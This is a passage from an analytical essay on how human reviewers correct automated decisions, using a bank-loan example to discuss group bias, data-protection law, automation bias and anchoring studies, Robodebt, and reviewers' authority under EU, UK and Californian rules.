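Group B's scores are right on average, so adding points to them wouldn't correct an error. The reviewer can help only by finding facts, such as a job contract, that distinguish the safer borrowers from the others who scored 0.60.

### Is the correction fair to everyone else?

If the reviewer adds 0.08 and approves the loan, the best estimate for the applicant rises from 0.64 to 0.72. Someone with a long credit history and a score of 0.68 may feel cheated, because they scored higher than the applicant originally did and were refused a loan. But the best estimate for that person is still 0.68, so the bank has applied the same cut-off to the best estimate for each.

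People with short histories who also scored 0.64 but never wrote to the bank have a stronger complaint, because the bank knows they have the same claim to the extra 0.08.

The 0.08 correction is also only an average for the group. The model might understate repayment by 0.12 for people who have paid rent on time for years and by 0.02 for everyone else with a short history. A reviewer should therefore start from 0.08 and then look at the person's own record.

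A bank can usually make one more loan without refusing anybody else, but correcting one person's result for a job or a place at medical school takes that place away from another. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion when the city of New Haven threw out an exam after white candidates did much better than Black ones. Under the ruling, an employer needs strong evidence that the exam exposes it to liability for indirect discrimination before it can discard the results, and a gap in scores isn't enough. This seems a reasonable standard for reopening a competition that others have won, though it would be too strict for a bank that can make another loan.

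Corrections based on a protected characteristic are legally riskier. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even with accurate statistics about the two groups. A bank that added 0.08 to every woman's score to correct an error affecting women would risk breaking the same equality rules. Repairing the model with better inputs for everyone, such as rent payments, would be safer.

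### Using sensitive data to find bias

The bank can easily sort its borrowers by length of credit history, but Article 9 of the GDPR bans it from using data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Article 9 doesn't cover sex or age, though an organisation may have chosen not to collect them. Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) had to infer gender from first names to measure gender bias on the site.

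The EU's AI Act of 2024 contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems (roughly, the companies that develop them) use sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. High-risk systems included those that assess people's creditworthiness. A bank that used an outside supplier's model was only a deployer and couldn't rely on the exception, even though its own choice of cut-off might cause the bias.

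That changed in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament approved an amending law on 16 June and the member states' governments followed on 29 June, according to the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it entered into force. (This law is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.) The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to AI systems that aren't high-risk. An organisation that relies on it must meet six conditions:

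- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and it documents that access.
- It doesn't give any other party access to the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
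- It records why it needed sensitive data.

Article 4a allows deployers to look for bias but expressly does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the same law postponed their duties, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

Barnes & Thornburg's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion On Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in January to keep the test of strict necessity. The final text keeps it, but EDRi and eight other civil society organisations still object to the exception. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they warn that it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and that pseudonymisation gives weak protection because advanced AI tools can re-identify people.

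The danger is real, but without an exception like this a bank can't draw up a reliable table for ethnic origin, and a biased model may keep refusing people without anyone noticing the bias. The deletion rule limits the danger, but once the bank has corrected the bias and deleted the data, it can't use them to check a year later whether the bias has returned.

Article 4a is about correcting bias in systems, so it probably doesn't allow a reviewer to look up an applicant's ethnic origin when deciding a case. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 similarly allows organisations to use some sensitive data to monitor equality, but explicitly not to make decisions about a particular person. The reviewer should therefore get the table, and the analysts should keep the sensitive data.

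### Do people correct a biased system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system they knew to be biased (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to imitate work. They also received money and chose how much of it to return, which imitated a loan. The researchers then trained a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality to predict how applicants would do, and a "fair" one that didn't.

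Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third decided alone, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers told the group using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still shifted their choices. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

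Before choosing, participants had also stated which kinds of applicants they favoured, and those preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, and asked for guidance on when to overrule an AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

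Studies of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to support the opposite conclusion. Staff there answer the child abuse hotline mentioned earlier and decide which families the county should investigate. The hotline's scoring tool, which displayed some wrong scores because of a technical fault, scores each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that the child will enter foster care is high enough, the tool flags the case, and staff can override the flag only with a supervisor's approval.

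*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen. Staff sent 66% of flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent nearly 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise.

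Staff still followed most of the mistaken flags. The fault was more like the loan applicant's unpaid bill than the bias against short credit histories, because the tool had wrong data about particular families. Staff could find the right data in the county's records or hear it on the phone, and they had also learned the work before the tool existed.

A study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined race directly. It found that staff using the tool treated Black and white children more equally than the tool alone would have. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The corrected shares of children sent for investigation were:

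| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The staff prevented the tool from producing a gap of 17.9 points. But their own gap hardly changed after the tool arrived, so they may have kept making much the same decisions as before without noticing any bias in the scores. The row for the tool alone also depends on an assumption about which scores would trigger an investigation. Correcting the data reversed another result, with the tool going from 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it to 2 points less accurate.

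The results from Europe and Allegheny conflict less than they appear to. The professionals in the European experiment saw only the facts the AI had already used, so they had nothing to check its grades against. Staff in Allegheny had the call, the records and their training. Neither study shows anyone detecting a group-wide error from individual files, and the European one suggests that a general warning about bias isn't enough. A warning that gave the size of the error and explained what to do about it might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

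Newer studies are just as divided. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that participants followed even a moderately biased system up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that they chose applicants from different groups at equal rates without AI, so the bias came from the advice.

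Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging pattern among real recruiters, in data on 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, where Kaya works. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters ignored the AI and searched on their own, and 0.85 when they checked its recommendations before searching. Recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, so the two groups of jobs may have differed. They couldn't see applicants' names, photos or gender, so they probably weren't deliberately correcting for gender. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny of each CV made the difference.

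Staff can also be biased, and a model may help to reduce that bias. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American child-protection agency, where teams had access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reported families. The teams discussed each family and were free to ignore the score. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than others, and access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children. This result is tentative because only 4% of the children were Black. The researchers also estimate that the teams prevented the excess investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that the algorithm alone would have caused.

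Reviewers can introduce prejudice as well as remove it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The review *Man and machine* describes research in which departures from an algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black people. A bank that gives its reviewers more discretion should compile the same table for their decisions as for the model's.

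### Only those who ask

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the cases that people bring. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 10% contest the refusal, in the second only 2%, and half of those who contest succeed. Review then corrects 50 refusals in the first group and 10 in the second. The model treated the two groups equally badly, but review makes their outcomes unequal and leaves 1,940 of the 2,000 mistakes in place.

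These rates are plausible. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Not all these refusals were automated, and people probably appeal the clearest mistakes first, so the success rate is weak evidence about the refusals nobody appealed.

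American local authorities commonly use statistical models to value homes for property tax, and owners can appeal the valuation. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that Black and Hispanic residents paid 10 to 13% more tax for the same public services. In the Chicago area, owners from minority groups were less likely to appeal and less likely to win, and they got smaller reductions when they won, so appeals widened the gap.

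When some people are more likely to appeal than others, an organisation also gets a distorted picture of its errors. If the bank looks for faults in its model by reading letters, it will hear about the problems of people who write them. Making it easier to object would reduce this distortion, but the bank also needs to look for errors in its decisions about people who don't object.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes one way to choose cases for review, which is to look for individual decisions that would change if the candidate belonged to another group. It tests how many of these decisions human reviewers would find by checking a given number of files. The alternatives are to pick files at random or to review everyone in the disadvantaged group, which takes more work and includes many people the bias didn't affect. Such checks can reach people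 who never ask for a review.

### From one review to all the similar cases

An organisation can also use successful reviews to avoid dealing with a wider fault. From 2016, an automated Australian scheme known as Robodebt averaged people's annual income over 26 fortnights and used the result to demand repayment of benefits. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and claimed benefits only in the second half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when they had no work. The method systematically produced false debts for people with irregular incomes.

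For almost three years, individual reviews helped only the people who brought them. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted the outcomes without appealing but carried on with the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero before the court could rule on the method. That November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, it finally conceded that a debt was unlawful. In May 2020 the government promised to refund 470,000 debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars.

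A bank that wanted to avoid this could proceed as follows:

1. The reviewer records that the applicant's complaint may point to a pattern, and passes it to analysts.
2. The analysts test it against repayment records by group.
3. If they confirm the error, the bank stops automatically refusing people with short histories who score from 0.62 up to 0.70. Below 0.62, adding 0.08 wouldn't bring anyone up to the cut-off.
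4. The bank searches its past refusals for people in the same range and offers them a new decision.
5. Developers repair the model, and analysts check the results for new borrowers.

The fourth step depends on records of refused applications, which data protection law requires the bank to delete once it no longer needs them. The bank should keep these records at least long enough for a pattern to emerge, and explain why it is keeping them.

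Article 22(3) gives rights to the person affected and doesn't expressly require the controller to reopen anyone else's case. The GDPR's principle that processing must be fair supports reopening other cases, but the principle is vague. Once the postponed duties in the AI Act apply, providers will have to correct high-risk systems that break its rules and inform deployers. This should lead to repairs, but people already refused won't necessarily get new decisions.

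Some laws limit the reopening of past decisions. Under section 27 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, when a tribunal or court finds that the department has misread the law in one person's case, other claimants generally benefit only from the date of that ruling. The rule protects public budgets from large arrears, but it favours whoever appeals first and reduces what the department owes for a long-running error.

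The way to correct past cases depends on the decision. An authority that has wrongly collected a debt can refund it without waiting for a request. A bank can't simply pay out a loan it refused a year ago, because the applicant's income may have changed and they may no longer want the money, so it has to invite them to apply again. Someone who has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate has lost money that they won't get back through a late approval. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but they would have to prove a breach, and it is uncertain whether a statistical error the bank didn't know about would count as one.

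## Judging independently of the first result

A reviewer may have the right data, know about the model's bias and intend to judge the case afresh, but still have seen the first result. Suppose the reviewer has read the file and the job contract and would put the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.80, but knows that the system's estimate was 0.64. A weighted average shows how the two figures might combine:

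final estimate = w × 0.64 + (1 − w) × 0.80

Here w is the weight the reviewer gives the machine's score. If w is 0.6, the final estimate is 0.704 and the bank grants the loan. If w is 0.7, the estimate is 0.688 and the refusal stands. The decision changes when w is 0.625, and hardly anyone could tell whether they had given a score slightly more or less weight than that.

Giving the score some weight can be reasonable, because it draws on thousands of past loans and the reviewer may be overconfident. But if the reviewer reached 0.80 by starting from the score and then considering the contract, averaging the two numbers counts the same data twice. The score of 0.64 also reflects the mistaken bill. If the bank corrects the bill first and shows the reviewer the new score of 0.68, the reviewer can give that score a weight of up to 0.83 and still approve the loan.

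### Four kinds of distortion

Anchoring is the pull of a first figure on a later judgement, and it can happen even when people don't trust the figure. In an experiment published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled dice, which the researchers had secretly loaded, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled three proposed about five. The usual explanation, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start from the figure and adjust it, but stop as soon as they reach a plausible value.

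Automation bias involves trust, or at least convenience. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the idea to research on cockpit crews, who used automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. The bias leads to errors of omission, as when a reviewer doesn't check the bill because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when a reviewer reads the contract but follows the system's refusal anyway.

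An experiment can separate the effect of a number from the effect of its source by showing everyone the same number and varying where they think it came from. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this in three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants, who decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after being told that either an algorithm or a person had predicted the teachers' performance. Kazim and Tomlinson report that participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the person, and that civil servants, tested shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, were less likely to follow it. The number may still have anchored participants equally whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a person.

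A reviewer may also search selectively for facts that confirm the refusal, for example by asking the new employer about the probation period but not the salary. Finally, an organisation may be reluctant to admit an error. Unlike with the other three, the reviewer may judge the case correctly and still confirm the refusal to avoid embarrassing the bank. Individuals have a similar motive. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though the reversal had improved the result.

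Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use a formula that separates some of these errors:

odds of approving = (evidence)^α × (system's output)^β × (prior belief)^γ

For an unbiased reviewer, all three exponents are 1. In an invented example, the evidence favours approval by 3 to 1, the system's refusal counts 2 to 1 against approval (0.5), and the reviewer starts slightly sceptical (0.8). The reviewer approves if the result is above 1.

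| Distortion | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | Approve |
| Anchoring on the output (β = 2) | 3 × 0.5² × 0.8 = 0.6 | Refuse |
| Too much weight on the prior belief (γ = 2) | 3 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.96 | Refuse |
| Overlooking half of the favourable evidence | 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 | Refuse |

Two of the distortions give the same result, so you can't tell from the outcome alone what went wrong. Hiding the output would help a reviewer who anchors on it, but not one who already doubted people with short credit histories before opening the file.

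### Early experiments on order, reflection and time

A wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

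One possible remedy is for reviewers to judge the case before seeing the automated output. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the output immediately reported it in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. The difference came mainly from findings that weren't critical for the animal.

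Judging first reduced agreement with the AI but didn't improve accuracy. Radiologists who judged first were 90% accurate, compared with 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. On findings where experts usually agree, those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With 19 participants, such small differences are uncertain. Those who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI, so they may have anchored on their own first answer rather than the AI's.

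Another approach is to force people to stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

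When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forced pause or choice and 49% for people who had no AI. The difference between 8% and 27% is fairly large (0.66 standard deviations). Over all the questions, though, forcing a pause or choice made practically no difference (57% against 56%), and both groups did better than people without AI (42%). The three forms of forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no special support to deciding before seeing the suggestion.

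Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time helps people reject a model's wrong predictions. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, told them that the model was 85% accurate, and reversed its prediction in eight of the 36 test cases. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Disagreement on the other cases stayed at about 10%, so the extra time helped people reject wrong predictions without making them disagree more in general. But the experiment varied the time only by seconds, so it doesn't show that a reviewer who spends another hour on a loan file will judge it independently of the first score.

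### Experiments with language models

The advice in those experiments was a label, a number or a short suggestion. A language model also supplies arguments, which give a reviewer more to check but can make a wrong answer more convincing.

A round-up of medical trials in *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Training doesn't eliminate it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six cases with access to advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage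 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A warning about the particular case works better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. A bank could give its reviewers a similar warning with the conflict ratio, which measures how much comparable models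 disagree about one applicant.

General prompts to reflect have done less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people checked AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. None of the prompts reduced overreliance significantly compared with having no prompt. The abstract describes the question about assumptions as the most effective, but its only significant advantage was over the what-if question.

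In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Both groups scored higher than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Judging first can therefore lead to worse decisions when the advice is good.

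Everett and colleagues also found that the model anchored on the doctors' diagnoses, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases, all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's answer 48% of the time when the model had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A bank that asks a language model to check a reviewer's provisional view should therefore get the model's own assessment before showing it that view.

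In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign this support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a written first answer doesn't protect a reviewer from a wrong argument that seems to have good sources.

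### Advice before a decision and review after a complaint

None of these experiments tested a review that someone had asked for. The participants made a first decision with advice, whereas a reviewer at the bank reconsiders the bank's decision after the applicant disputes it.

A person's objection can make the reviewer less vulnerable to automation bias. An applicant who writes that the unpaid bill is a mistake tells the reviewer where to look, more specifically than any of the prompts in the experiments did. The system is also probably wrong more often about people who object than about those who don't, so a reviewer who suspects an error in these cases is more likely to be right.

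Other differences could make the distortion worse. Rejecting a suggestion before anyone has acted on it does the organisation no harm, while reversing a refusal means admitting that the bank may have turned away a good customer. The experiments didn't include this motive for upholding the first result. Professional reviewers also face consequences that volunteers answering practice questions don't, which could make them more careful or more afraid of approving a loan that goes bad.

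Laboratory effects don't always show up in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could hardly tell doctors' notes from consultations with a chatbot's help from those without it. They also found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. The chatbot may still have influenced the doctors in ways their notes didn't reveal, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer will adopt whatever the screen displays.

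The experiments make it likely that a first result will bias reviewers towards it. They don't show how strong the effect will be, and they provide little evidence on whether a reviewer who has noticed the error will be willing to correct it.

### Should the bank hide the first result?

Forensic science is a closer parallel, because a second examiner often checks a colleague's finding. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners, who knew what the first had concluded, confirmed the match. Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, but described it as the mistaken Madrid pair. Four of the five no longer declared a match.

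In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammogram. In the Netherlands, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that screening detected a larger share of cancers when the second radiologist didn't know the first one's result, but that more healthy women had to come back for further tests.

The argument for hiding the score from the bank's reviewer rests on four premises:

1. A reviewer who sees the score will give it too much weight.
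2. A reviewer who doesn't see it can't be influenced by it.
3. The reviewer can judge the case well enough without it.
4. Nothing in the first result is needed for the review.

The first premise is well supported for wrong scores, but not for scores in general. The veterinary radiologists would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. If most contested refusals were correct, reviewers who gave the score a lot of weight might do well on average, though that would not help the applicants who were wrongly refused.

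The second is only partly true, because a reviewer who gets a complaint about a refusal knows that the bank refused, even if the 0.64 is hidden. The bank could mix contested cases with new applications so that the reviewer couldn't tell them apart, but someone would have to remove every reference to the refusal from the applicant's letter.

The third depends on the reviewer. In the experiment with meals, people who worked without AI did best on the cases the AI got wrong but worst overall. A loan officer who doesn't know how often people with similar finances repay may also do worse without a score, even if the officer is better than the model at interpreting the contract.

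The fourth premise is false. The applicant says that the system used a bill they don't owe, and a reviewer who can't see what the system used can't confirm this, correct the file or tell the applicant what happened. A blinded reviewer might approve the loan for other reasons and leave the bill in the credit file, where it could lead to another refusal. The reviewer also couldn't answer an objection about how the model treats short credit histories. The bank therefore has a good reason to hide the first result at the start of the review, but not throughout it.

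### A provisional judgement, then a comparison

In a two-stage review, an employee other than the reviewer would first prepare a file with the application, the contract and the evidence about the disputed bill, but without the score, the cut-off or the system's reasons. The reviewer would write down a provisional estimate and the main reasons for it before opening the system's output and the applicant's objections to it.

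A useful rule for the second stage would be that the reviewer may change the provisional estimate only because of a fact or a flaw in the reasoning, and shouldn't average it with the system's score merely because the two differ. In the loan case, the reviewer's estimate of 0.80 is 0.16 above the system's 0.64. Removing the bill raises the system's score to 0.68, which accounts for 0.04 of the difference, and the contract accounts for the other 0.12. Since this explains the whole difference, the reviewer has no reason to move towards the score. But if the output showed a second loan that the reviewer had overlooked, the reviewer should lower the estimate.

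The reviewer would also answer the objections at this stage. If the applicant complains about how the system treats people with short credit histories, the reviewer can compare the system's output with the bank's figures for that group. An objection may also reveal something the reviewer missed in the provisional judgement.

Fogliato and colleagues, Everett and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues tested part of this procedure by having some participants decide before seeing the output, with mixed results. Everett and colleagues also had the model describe where its assessment matched the doctor's and where it differed, but they didn't test this comparison separately. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in recordings of sleeping patients. The specialists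 counted the awakenings more accurately when they used the AI to check their finished work than when they had its help from the start. But checking afterwards took longer, and most of them preferred help from the start.

None of these studies tested removing the first result from a contested file, the rule about changing the estimate, or a comparison that included objections from the person affected. The procedure is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but a bank should try it on a sample of cases before adopting it. The bank should also check whether reviewers hold too firmly to their own estimates, since a reviewer who has written down 0.80 may defend it as stubbornly as the veterinary radiologists defended their diagnoses.

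The two-stage procedure also does little about an organisation's reluctance to admit error. A reviewer can estimate 0.80 without seeing the score and then find an excuse to confirm the refusal. Recording the provisional estimate only makes this more awkward.

### Automation bias in judicial review

When an English public authority refuses a benefit, the claimant may be able to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in April 2023 that courts hadn't yet applied the principles of judicial review to automation bias, but they identified several that might fit.

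An official who follows a risk score and ignores a medical report may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration. An official who uses a score for a purpose it wasn't designed for may have relied on something irrelevant or made an error of fact. If the official relies so heavily on the score that they don't learn enough about the case, they may breach the duty of inquiry from *Tameside*.

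An official who follows every recommendation without reflection may also have fettered their discretion, meaning they have given up a choice the law requires them to make. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender* (1970) on this point. The housing minister had refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court set the refusal aside because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. By analogy, an official who always refuses when the system recommends refusal has let the system decide.

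These grounds fit automation bias better than anchoring. Suppose a benefits official reads all the evidence, makes the necessary inquiries and keeps an open mind, but gives the score slightly too much weight, like the bank's reviewer who arrives at 0.688. English courts generally let the decision-maker choose how much weight to give each relevant consideration, unless the result is irrational. The official's mistake could therefore change the outcome without giving the claimant a ground for review.

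Some cases will also be much easier for claimants to prove than others. If the decision ignores an important medical report, the claimant can point to the omission, and the court needn't ask whether automation bias caused it. It is harder to show that officials have become too dependent on a system, for example because everyone it flags as high risk gets an unfavourable decision. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the best evidence to be data on how often officials depart from the system's recommendations, but authorities may not collect such data in enough detail or publish them. Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that officials were too dependent, because careful officials would also usually agree with an accurate system. The claimant would need evidence that officials followed the system even when the file gave them a good reason not to.

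## Authority, competence and time to change the outcome

A reviewer at the bank may conclude that the applicant should get the loan and still be unable to grant it. The software may only let the reviewer confirm the refusal, a manager may discourage approvals below the cut-off, or the reviewer may have 60 other letters to get through. Whether reviewers can act on their own judgement depends on how the bank has set up the job.

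The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines, known as WP251, require a reviewer with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", who assesses all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a later text from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists more detailed criteria for judging whether a person really takes part in a decision. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guide calls for reviewers to have genuine authority to override the system and manageable workloads.

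The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper is mainly about people who supervise a system while it runs, and it offers no legal interpretation, but most of its conditions also make sense for a later review.

California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that generally require businesses using automated technology for significant decisions to let people opt out, starting in January 2027. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information the person submits. Employers can rely on other exceptions for hiring, so a rejected job applicant may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Federal financial privacy law, rather than these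 rules, covers much of the data in a bank loan application.

| Text | Power to change the result | Understanding of the system | Access to the full file | Enough time per case | No penalty for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2018) | Yes | Only "capability" | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AEPD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (draft guide) | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes, no figure | Yes, with a caveat |
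| EDPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, no figure | Yes |
| ICO (draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California | Yes | Yes, of its output | Must consider the person's evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All six texts require the reviewer to have the power to change the result. They differ most on giving reviewers time, which costs the organisation money, and on protecting them from penalties, which reduces its control over its staff.

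### Power to change the result

The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole. An algorithm predicts the risk of reoffending, a judge decides, and a prison officer carries out the decision. The officer can't change the prediction or the decision, so involving the officer adds nothing.

Someone can also have the formal power to change an outcome but be unable to use it. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager gets an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the system has confused two employees, but nobody has explained how to correct the mistake.

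None of the texts settles whether a reviewer must be able to depart from the organisation's policy as well as from the system's output. This matters for the loan applicant because a reviewer who may correct data but may not lend below the 0.70 cut-off cannot act on the job contract. The bank can reasonably limit the power to lend below the cut-off, for example by passing loans above 50,000 euros to a senior colleague, as long as that colleague also reads the file.

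The power to change a decision is also of little use if the review comes too late. The AEPD mentions decisions about boarding a flight or attending an event, where the harm is done before anyone can step in. The UK's one-month limit for responding to a request is tolerable for many loan decisions but much harder on someone who has lost their income. An organisation that can't review such cases within days should consider suspending the decision until the review is done.

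### Knowledge of the system and of the subject

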